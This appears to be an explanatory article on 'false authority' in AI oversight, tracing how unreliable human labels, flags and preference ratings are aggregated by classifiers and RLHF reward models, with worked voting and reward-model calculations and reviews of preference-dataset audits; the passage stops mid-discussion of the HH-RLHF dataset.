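# False authority from automation: unreliable human labels, flags and feedback in AI oversight

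## From a person's judgement to a machine's output

Most AI systems that sort, score or converse depend on human judgements. People marked emails as spam, outlined tumours on scans, or picked the better of a chatbot's two answers. When software turns these judgements into a score or verdict, readers may take the result as more objective than the people who made them. The output has false authority if neither those people's reliability nor the processing justifies the added trust. How often this happens is unsettled, partly because some of the added trust is deserved.

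In an invented case, a member of an online gardening group writes to a friend, "Touch my tomatoes again and you're dead." Another member, who knows neither of them, presses the report button. That report is a flag, meaning a person's statement that an item or account needs action. It puts the message in a queue at the company that runs the site, where a contractor called Mara has about fifteen seconds per item and two buttons, "harmful" and "not harmful". Her instructions are to mark threats of violence as harmful and, when unsure, to prefer "harmful". She thinks the message is probably a joke but presses "harmful".

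Neither button records Mara's doubt. Two colleagues get the same message. One agrees with her, but the other has read the earlier posts in the thread and presses "not harmful". The company keeps the majority answer, and a script copies the message into a table with two columns, one for the text and one for a 1 (harmful) or a 0 (not harmful). The 1 this message receives is a label, the answer a person attaches to an item, which developers use to train or score a model. The table has no column for Mara's name, her fifteen seconds, the wording of her instructions or her colleague's dissent.

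Engineers train a classifier on several hundred thousand such rows. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Mara's answer slightly changes a great many of these numbers, but so do everyone else's answers, so nobody can simply read hers back out. The rule about unsure cases also affects the classifier, which now leans the way the company wanted its reviewers to lean, though nobody would find the rule by looking at the numbers. Finally, the engineers choose a cut-off of 0.8, and the site removes any message that scores above it.

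Months later, a user called Tom loses a board game to his sister and writes "next time you're dead". The classifier returns 0.86, the site removes the message, and Tom gets a notice that says "Our system detected a violation." The word "detected" suggests that the violation is an established fact. A more accurate notice would tell him that his message resembles others that hurried contractors marked harmful, under orders to err towards removal and sometimes over a colleague's objection. Tom might well dispute that. If he appeals anyway, the employee who handles the appeal sees 0.86 beside his message and may count it as an independent second opinion, although the classifier learned to score messages from the labels of people like Mara.

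Mara's mark and the flag that sent her the message are both human inputs, which are judgements that people supply to an automated system as labels, flags, ratings or preferences. The table leaves out their provenance, which is the record of who made a judgement, under what instructions and conditions, and what happened to it afterwards. The whole chain of people and software, from the report button to the employee who hears Tom's appeal, is an oversight pipeline.

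Real datasets have lost records of doubt in much the same way. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every "ground truth", the set of labels that developers treat as correct. One of their examples is a 1981 collection of mushroom descriptions that became a common benchmark. Its labels came from a field guide that listed some species as of "unknown edibility", and the dataset labels those species "poisonous". That is sound advice for someone picking mushrooms, but it is wrong as a record of what the experts knew, and the dataset no longer shows which mushrooms they were unsure about.

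Some papers also omit who labelled the data and what instructions the labellers received. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a study led by R. Stuart Geiger, examined papers that trained classifiers on Twitter data. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up covering many more disciplines, restates the earlier results. Among the Twitter papers that reported a new human-labelled dataset, about 75% gave some information about who the labellers were and 55% gave their number. Only 11% released the dataset, and none reported what crowdworkers earned. An omission doesn't prove that the research team kept no record, but it leaves readers without information they need to judge the labels.

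### Ratings, preferences and reward models

Human judgement shapes chatbots less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly or prefer over alternatives. The standard form has three stages and starts from a model that has already learned to continue text.

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them.
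2. The model produces several answers to the same request and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores outputs in place of people.
3. The chatbot generates answers in bulk, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards whatever scores well.

In the third stage, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters, and no person reads most of them. The model was trained only on which answers the raters preferred, so a choice based on checking the facts was recorded the same way as one based on a confident tone.

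The group of raters can be small. Högberg and colleagues point to the team that aligned a version of GPT-3 in 2022 with the help of 40 contractors. The team warned that the contractors were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" whom the model would affect. The stakes have risen since then. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in AI capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, which include RLHF. Some of those techniques use automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. No such check exists for tact or harmfulness, so developers have to rely on somebody's preference.

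### A version that an experiment could refute

False authority is trust in a machine's output beyond what the reliability of its human sources and its processing warrants. It is hard to measure directly, because one would first have to know how much trust is warranted. A narrower claim, that people accept a judgement more readily when they are told a machine made it, can be tested. Researchers could show two groups the same judgement, which keeps its reliability fixed, and tell one group that a person made it and the other that a machine did. They might find no difference, or the opposite effect.

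The experiment has to hold reliability fixed because processing sometimes justifies extra trust. For instance, pooling several people's independent answers can cancel some of their errors. Even then, a clear difference between the groups would show only that the machine's name adds trust, not which group trusted the judgement appropriately. To call the added trust false, an experimenter also has to know how reliable the judgement was. If Mara's judgements were correct 95% of the time and readers dismissed them whenever they saw her name, replacing it with the machine's name would bring their trust closer to what the judgements deserved.

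Three neighbouring problems are easy to confuse with this one. The most familiar is biased data. In 1996 the computer-ethics scholars Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three categories, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives as preexisting (from social institutions and practices), technical (from technical constraints) and emergent (from the context of use). All three can lead a system to treat people unfairly. False authority concerns how much credit readers give the output, and one can occur without the other. Geiger and colleagues recount that Amazon trained a hiring classifier on its managers' past decisions, which carried the company's gender gap into the model. The company scrapped the system once the bias came to light, so whatever authority its rankings had did not last.

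Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of a warning from it, despite available evidence to the contrary. It can occur even when no human judgement lies behind the output, as when a pilot believes a broken gauge against every other sign in the cockpit. False authority can occur without contrary evidence. Tom's sister, for example, may believe the notice because nothing contradicts it.

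A company can also shift blame deliberately, pointing at "the system" when users complain even though it knows its labels are unreliable. The blog post *Always beware of mathwashing!* (2020) quotes a definition of mathwashing that covers both the misconception that "because math is involved, algorithms are automatically neutral" and organisations' use of that misconception to avoid responsibility. These are worth separating because an organisation can exploit its audience's misconception without sharing it.

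### Where the idea comes from

The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, includes in its *GIGO* entry the sardonic phrase "garbage in, gospel out", for people's readiness to over-trust computer output. The phrase is a variant of "garbage in, garbage out", the idea that faulty input produces faulty output, for which Geiger and colleagues cite sources as early as Charles Babbage in 1864. Trust in machines also predates computers. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) describes how nineteenth-century makers of scientific atlases turned to photographs and self-recording instruments because they distrusted their own urge to interpret. A machine worked without impatience or fatigue and had no theories, and it offered what Daston and Galison call "freedom from will", an ideal they name mechanical objectivity.

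Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) gives a political explanation, based on the cases of British actuaries, French state engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* summarises him, officials turn to quantitative rules when they lack the standing to defend their experts' judgement, so that outsiders can inspect how decisions are made. On this account, people trust the procedure because they have no reason to trust the person. That is often sensible. In an example from the same entry, a visitor from Mexico and a local disagree about whether a day in Durham was hot, but both accept that it was 21°C.

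The thermometer also shows the limit of the analogy with AI. The atlas makers wanted machines that would record nature without anyone's opinion intervening, but a classifier like the one that caught Tom is built from people's opinions. In a talk, Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who worked in finance and then in data science, calls an algorithm "an opinion embedded in math" and says that building one takes a historical dataset and a definition of success (O'Neil, 2025). In the gardening group's case, the dataset is Mara's table, and success means agreeing with it.

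*Trust in Data Science* (2020) draws on the older histories by Porter and by Daston and Galison to study corporate data projects. In law, Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that algorithmic decisions seem more reliable because they appear free of human prejudice, although fallible people make the models. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a lecture meant to rid mathematics students of the "myth of impartiality". Teachers, lawyers and historians have found this attitude common enough to argue against, but these works don't measure how strongly a given reader holds it when reading a given notice.

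### Four links

For false authority to do the harm that its critics fear, four things have to be true together:

1. The human inputs are unreliable.
2. Processing hides the fault or enlarges it.
3. People trust the output more than they would trust its source.
4. The error therefore survives, where someone would otherwise have caught it.

Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Suppose reviewers judge 100 messages and get 30 wrong. Readers let half of all verdicts stand when they think a person made them, and 80% when they think a machine did, whether or not the verdicts are right. If processing leaves the errors unchanged, 15 wrong verdicts stand under the reviewers' names and 24 under the machine's, so attributing the verdicts to the machine adds nine. If processing instead halves the errors to 15, only 12 wrong verdicts stand under the machine's name. That is fewer than the 15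 that stand under the reviewers' names without processing, even though readers defer to the machine as much as before. We can therefore conclude very little from knowing only that labels are bad, or only that people defer to machines.

*Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) also lists four steps where trust in an analysis can break down: turning a real-world goal into a goal for the available data, turning that second goal into a mathematical problem, choosing an algorithm to solve it, and writing the code. These steps mostly fall within the second link, after a person has made the label and before a reader believes the answer.

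Researchers audit the first link by giving the same items to other people, or to better-informed ones, and counting the disagreements. The results will differ by task. Geiger and colleagues cite an error rate of about 3–5% for practising radiologists, but radiologists work under very different conditions from Mara, who had fifteen seconds and two buttons.

The evidence on the second link comes from formal analysis, which works out what a vote or a score can preserve, and from training experiments, in which researchers deliberately corrupt some labels and observe how the model behaves. Ordinary accuracy figures are a poor guide here because developers usually test a model on labelled data held back from training. A systematic fault in the labels therefore appears in the test too, and reproducing it raises the model's score. Geiger and colleagues describe a notorious 2016 paper that reported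 a classifier that could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with very high accuracy. The photos of criminals were mugshots and those of non-criminals came from professional networking profiles, and critics concluded that the classifier had learned to recognise smiles.

The choice of categories can also change the measured accuracy. In one project that Högberg and colleagues describe, a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. The investigators merged the types into five, trained a new classifier on the same pixels, and got 92%. Which figure is more useful depends on whether a mission planner needs the distinctions lost in the merger.

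Only experiments on people can test the third link, and the cleanest change only the named source of a judgement. Experiments in which people check wrong machine answers are more common. They measure how many errors people miss, which matters, but without a comparison group that believes a person gave the same answers, they can't show that people missed the errors because the answers were attributed to a machine.

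Evidence for the fourth link has to come from records of deployed systems, such as appeals, reversals and inspectors' reports. These records can show that a mistake stood for years, but they are weaker evidence of why it stood, because an error can persist after everyone has stopped trusting it. Katyal notes that many algorithms are proprietary and that courts have often refused defendants the source code of software that helped convict them. Such a defendant may completely distrust the output but still has no way to show what is wrong with it.

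## What labels, votes and scores keep and what they lose

Pooling people's answers can cancel some of their errors, but it can also turn a slim majority into near-certainty. The effect depends largely on whether people erred independently and whether the question had a right answer, and the pooled result doesn't show whether either was true.

### When a vote beats the voters

Suppose five people label a message independently, with two labels to choose from, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right, five ways to choose four, and one way for all five to be right, so the chance is

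10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The vote is right 83.7% of the time, and with eleven such people it would be right about 92% of the time. People are right to trust the vote more than a single voter.

This is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* draws two conclusions from it, that larger groups do better and that enormous ones are practically infallible, and calls both controversial. One condition is that voters are right more than half the time. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 32% of the time, less often than a single voter.

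The other condition is that people make their mistakes independently. Suppose the five people still average 70%, but all make the same mistake on 20% of the messages. On the other 80%, where their mistakes are independent, each person must be right 87.5% of the time. Their majority is then right on 98.4% of those messages, or 78.7% of all messages. Adding more people can raise that figure towards 80% but not above it.

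The tomato message is probably one of these items. Reviewers who see it without the thread will tend to call it a threat, no matter how many reviewers there are. The one colleague who had read the earlier posts was outvoted two to one. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that courtroom juries and many expert panels break the independence condition because their members all see the same evidence.

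Developers often check labels by measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different people give the same item the same label. This check doesn't catch mistakes that the annotators share. When the five people err independently, their unanimous verdicts are wrong about 1.4% of the time, but when they all make the same mistake on a fifth of the messages, about a third of their unanimous verdicts are wrong.

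### From a 60:40 split to 98%

Jury theorems also assume that a right answer exists. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls this the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. Chatbot raters often make choices where it is doubtful that a right answer exists, such as between a brisk reply and a gentle one to the same question. The reward model still turns their choices into scores.

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a reward, r, and ties the rewards to people's choices:

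P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here P(A over B) is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers A. Equal rewards give 50%, and only the gap between them matters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A. Training looks for the gap d that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

−0.6 ln(sigmoid(d)) − 0.4 ln(1 − sigmoid(d)).

The slope of this expression is sigmoid(d) − 0.6, so its minimum is where sigmoid(d) = 0.6. The odds of A over B are then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A gap of d corresponds to odds of e^d, so the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

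Anyone who knows the gap can work back to the 60:40 split, but can't tell what kind of split it was. Sixty raters in a hundred may firmly want A and forty firmly want B, or all hundred may hardly care and each pick A six times in ten. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one, though two per rater can under mild conditions.

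*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context". In its hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose advice they need to afford college.

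The proportions themselves change at the next step, when developers train the chatbot to earn high rewards. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. With only two possible answers, let s be the starting model's chance of giving A and p the trained model's chance. Training then maximises

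p r_A + (1 − p) r_B − β [p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s))].

The first two terms are the average reward and the bracket is the KL divergence. At the maximum the slope with respect to p is zero, which gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(s/(1 − s)) + (r_A − r_B)/β.

The final odds are the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). With even starting odds, a gap of ln 1.5 and a β of 0.1, the final odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer A about 98% of the time.

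Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the general formula for any number of answers. They used 0.1 as their default weight and 0.5 for a summarisation task. With even starting odds, the trained model's chance of giving the favoured answer varies as follows:

| Penalty weight β | Raters split 51:49 | Raters split 60:40 | Raters split 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
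| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |

Assuming even starting odds is a simplification. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, sampled pairs of answers from two small language models and found that the starting model very often gave one of the pair nearly all the probability. They suggest that differences in length may be the cause, since a longer answer's probability is the product of more token probabilities. If the starting model favours B nine to one and 60% of raters prefer A, a model trained with a weight of 1 gives A only 14% of the time. Developers can reduce these effects by stopping the training early, but Xiao and colleagues point out that this doesn't change the training target.

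Whether 98% is a fault depends on the question. Rafailov and colleagues observe that developers may want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but certainly don't want it to assert the misconception in half of its replies. Suppose 100 independent raters, each right 60% of the time, split 60:40 in favour of A on a matter of fact. Each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is correct by 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the 20-vote margin gives odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, that A is correct, so 98% is if anything too cautious. If the same raters split 60:40 on how blunt a letter of condolence should be, the reward gap is still 0.41, but now forty of them wanted something else and the chatbot almost never offers it.

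### Three answers or more

Pooling judgments about more than two answers also involves a voting rule, even if the developers don't think of it as one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting with unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often each answer beats another chosen at random.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets seven pairwise votes (five against green and two against blue), blue gets six, and green gets two. Red therefore gets the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, which nobody ranked first, blue would have won three to two.

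This matters for chatbots because a model usually generates the answers being compared, and it may produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard Bradley-Terry training isn't robust to such near-copies. Adding them can change the rewards of unrelated answers, so an answer's reward depends partly on what else the model happened to generate.

Many developers also take a majority vote on each comparison before training, as Mara's company did with its three reviewers. A 60:40 split then enters the data as 100:0. According to Halpern and colleagues, taking the majority vote replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so the same five people now produce a chatbot that favours blue.

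These problems are not unique to RLHF. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking can meet four conditions at once: accept every set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, order any two options without regard to a third, and avoid making one person a dictator. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which three established voting rules each pick a different winner from the same ballots. The Borda count also has merit, since it favours answers that few people strongly object to. Whether those answers are bland or considerate is partly a matter of taste.

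A less excusable failure comes from the form of the reward model. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a linear reward model, which scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, can't reproduce the Borda count, which respects unanimity. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a model can rank the answer every rater preferred below the alternative. Training fits the same few weights to all the comparisons at once, and it may get an undisputed pair wrong in order to fit the rest. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work showing that a reweighted loss can restore unanimity, so this failure looks fixable.

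Researchers disagree about how much users lose in practice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, questioned whether RLHF satisfies users even on average when their preferences differ, and found cases where the shortfall grows exponentially as people's choices track their preferences more closely. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential cases arise from a mismatch between the answers raters compared and the answers the starting model tends to give. Without the mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best achievable result. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the second looks more like a refinement than a rebuttal. It is a good defence of RLHF's average performance, but a chatbot can serve its average user nearly as well as possible and still fail the students who needed the Pell Grant.

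The raters may not have had a single favourite to report. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that many questions have several acceptable answers and that picking one winner conceals the others. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent may reasonably say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

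Chua and colleagues recruited 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot answers to 107 prompts about local culture, language and policy. Three people judged the three answers to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, meaning that two or more judges accepted each one. One model's answers came top on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73. Ties exaggerate that contrast, because on 44 prompts answers tied for first and an arbitrary rule picked the winner.

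The 79% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The judges accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted each answer independently at random with a 65% probability, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. On a stricter count, 23 prompts had at least two answers that all three judges accepted, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found no sign that people who accepted more answers strayed further from the consensus, though with 20 people they could have detected only a strong pattern. They also collected written reasons, some of which explain why a losing answer made sense locally.

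The study trained no reward model, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot would lose. Its more durable point is that raters asked only to pick the better of two answers never say whether the other one was acceptable, and no later processing can recover that information.

Disagreement of this sort seems common in other data too. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites a finding that over 30% of examples in two preference datasets contain disagreement, and that fewer than a quarter of those cases are plain labelling errors. The paper accepts that some settings need one decision, and gives the example of courts, which publish dissents alongside the binding majority ruling. Some reward models already keep part of the disagreement by learning a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score.

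### How a 53:47 tilt becomes a rule

A classifier can exaggerate a split without any reward model. Suppose reviewers mark 53% of borderline messages harmful and 47% not harmful, and nothing in the text predicts which they will choose. Whatever the message, the chance that its label is "harmful" is then 53%. If the classifier answers "harmful" with probability q, its expected accuracy is

0.53q + 0.47(1 − q) = 0.47 + 0.06q.

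When reviewers split 53% to 47% in favor of "harmful", a classifier's accuracy against their labels rises with q, the probability that it says "harmful", and is highest at q = 1. A classifier that says "harmful" at random 53% of the time, matching the reviewers' split, would score 50.2%, while one that always says "harmful" would score 53%. A developer who selects for accuracy therefore gets a classifier that always says "harmful", even though reviewers favored that label by only six percentage points.

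Slightly informative text doesn't change this. The odds of "harmful" start at 53/47, or about 1.13. A clue that favours "not harmful" by 1.1 to 1 lowers them to about 1.03, which is still better than even, so the verdict is still "harmful". *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) analyses the effect for a family of linear classifiers and concludes that it may be unavoidable when the features separate the categories poorly. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) finds a related problem when one group outnumbers another in the training data. Standard training can settle near a model of the majority group's traits and need much longer to learn the minority's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured amplification in experiments with people.

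In the 53:47 case, a well-calibrated classifier would give each message a score of 0.53, which is a fair summary of how the reviewers split. That information is lost when the site applies a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 removes all of these messages, while the 0.8 cut-off on Tom's site removes none.

### Counting one flag twice

Independence also matters when someone reads a score alongside the evidence that produced it. Suppose 5% of the messages in a group are harmful, and users flag 40% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. A flag is then four times as likely on a harmful message as on a harmless one, a likelihood ratio of 4. Of 1,000 messages, users flag 20 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so 20 of the 115 flagged messages, or 17%, are harmful. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by 4, from 1:19 to 4:19.

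Suppose software converts the flag into a risk score and displays it beside the message. If the score depends only on the flag, all 115 flagged messages get the same high score, and 20 of them are still harmful. A reviewer who treats the score as new evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, gets odds of 16 to 19, and believes there is a 46% chance that the message is harmful. If a colleague's note repeats the score and the reviewer counts that too, the estimate rises to 77%, although neither the score nor the note added any information to the flag.

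Real scores usually also draw on other information, such as the text or the account's history, which counts as additional evidence. If that information doubles the odds among messages that users have already flagged, the correct odds are 8 to 19, or a probability of about 30%, and ignoring the score would be a mistake too. The reviewer has to know what went into the score to choose between 17%, 30% and 46%.

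Sometimes the common source is harder to spot. If the employee who hears Tom's appeal follows the same rule as the original reviewers, to choose "harmful" when unsure, she may agree with the score partly because that rule influenced both. Similarly, a radiologist and software that read the same scan may agree because the same misleading shadow affected both readings.

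## Audits of human labels and preference data

Auditors have estimated that anywhere from about 1% to nearly half of the labels in popular preference datasets are wrong. Much of the variation comes from what they check a label against, which may be the same person's answer on another occasion, other people's answers, a model's judgment or a worked solution. A worked solution can settle a dispute over a label, but most preference data has none.

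### Asking the same person twice

Comparing a rater's labels for the same item at different times avoids the question of whose opinion is right. If a rater marks a message harmful on Monday and harmless on Thursday, at least one of those labels is a poor guide to whether the message is harmful.

It is normal for annotators to label some items differently the second time they see them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, hid 80 repeated items among those its two annotators labelled. One annotator changed 19 of the 80 labels (24%) and the other changed 13 (16%).

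Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings of chatbots waver because the rater had no preference to report. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Later researchers found that answers change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option, which raters choosing between two chatbot replies rarely get.

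The paper sorts responses into four types. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. Each example shows the scores one person gave the same reply to the same prompt.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, only a task that demands an answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
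| Constructed preference | An opinion put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | A misread reply or a misunderstood task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, in this case an unsettled one | A reply that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

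Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight the first type, improve the questions that produce the second, repair the task behind the third and train on the fourth. The counts are less informative than they look, because the team sorted the 44 cases by judgement, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. All 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk were classed as non-attitudes, but this was nearly guaranteed once the team decided that nobody could hold such a preference about a greeting. The team also examined only conflicting scores, so the 25 cases can't be used to estimate what share of all PRISM ratings lack an opinion behind them.

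To estimate how common conflicts are, the team matched prompts with similar embeddings (numerical representations of text) and looked for pairs that one person had rated at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) conflicted. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) did.

Both figures include some reasonable differences. In 70 of the 136 PRISM conflicts, the two replies were not identical, so the rater may have had reason to score them differently. The PluriHarms figure rests on seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the team considered one request more harmful than the other. In the three pairs it considered equivalent, which are a better test of consistency, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls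 at 100, and a differently worded request to do much the same thing at 0. The paper attributes this to the wording. Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor might also have taken the second request for an ordinary engineering question.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator conflicted on 56% of their own pairs, and concludes that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few bad annotators. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20% unless the inconsistent annotators rated few pairs. There were only 136 conflicts among the 683 pairs, so the half of annotators who conflicted at least 56% of the time can have rated no more than about 241 pairs between them. The median therefore comes from annotators who each contributed little evidence.

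### What happens when the inconsistent people leave

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. The inconsistency therefore wasn't random error, which would mostly cancel in a large enough vote. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

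Nearly one in five verdicts flipping is a lot for a company that trains a safety filter on them. But a flip is not necessarily a correction, since nothing outside the ratings establishes which verdict was right. Removing any group of annotators will flip some close votes, so the figure is most informative when compared with the share that flips after removing the same number of annotators at random. The rating scale may also explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Someone who scores every request at 100 passes a consistency test perfectly and has the highest possible average, so severe raters can be more consistent even if they think no harder than lenient ones. The paper leaves open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

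Inattention alone doesn't explain the annotators' inconsistency, because the conflicts persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation, so a company couldn't easily screen out inconsistent annotators before hiring them. It would have to repeat some questions and see whose answers change.

The paper acknowledges that repeating questions won't reveal when raters interpret the same word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, and a reward model trained on their labels will average the answers to two different questions. Asking the raters what they thought the word meant might reveal the difference.

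Inconsistent ratings are not always mistakes. A person who prefers reply A three times out of four may weakly prefer A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible. The same reader could reasonably find the reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next, but the case against using the "Hello" ratings is much stronger.

### Tired and distressed raters

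Fatigue is a simpler explanation for some changes of mind. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches and measured how many times in a row each gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh. Long runs are interpreted in the study as a sign that people are labelling with little thought.

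Run lengths alone are weak evidence that the annotators were labeling on autopilot, because they also depend on the material. With three equally common labels in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label fits 60% of the items and the other two fit 20% each, the average rises to about 1.8 even without fatigue. Agreement between the annotators fell most steeply in the same late batches, which gives the autopilot reading some support, but one of the three annotators showed only a weak trend.

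The two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* showed little sign of tiring within a batch. But one of them labelled 5.6% of one group of items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which that annotator labelled on a different day. This shift between days was larger than any drift within a batch. Five annotators across the two studies are too few to show how much fatigue matters in commercial labelling.

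Distress could do more damage than tiredness if it pushed many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under sustained strain may favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If strained raters supplied 20% of the labels and were 15 percentage points more likely than usual to pick the comforting reply, the share of all labels favouring that reply would rise by 3 points (0.2 × 15), turning an even split into 53:47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

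Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, the standard correction is to divide the headcount by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the workforce provides as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among chatbot raters, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer 0.1 only as an illustration.

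Evidence of strain on labellers comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, insecure contracts and little mental health support. Contractors may move these workers to rating chatbots. Some chatbot prompts also concern abuse or self-harm, so raters who have never been moderators could see distressing material too. Public records don't show how often either happens, or whether it affects raters' choices.

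If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validating replies should grow with the amount of disturbing material that person has seen. The companies that employ the raters could test this because they have each rater's work history, which outsiders lack. If preferences stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in the topics, models and instructions, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

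### Two audits of one dataset

HH-RLHF is a widely used public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each entry holds two chatbot replies and a record of which one a person preferred. The dataset has 160,800 such pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. One audit estimated that 39% of the dataset's samples are noisy. Another confirmed 191 errors in the test pairs, or 2.2%.

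The 39% comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, an open-source program that looks for labels a trained classifier contradicts with high confidence, and it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. The 321,600 samples are exactly twice the number of training pairs, so Cleanlab apparently checked each reply separately, with the preferred one labelled good and the other bad.

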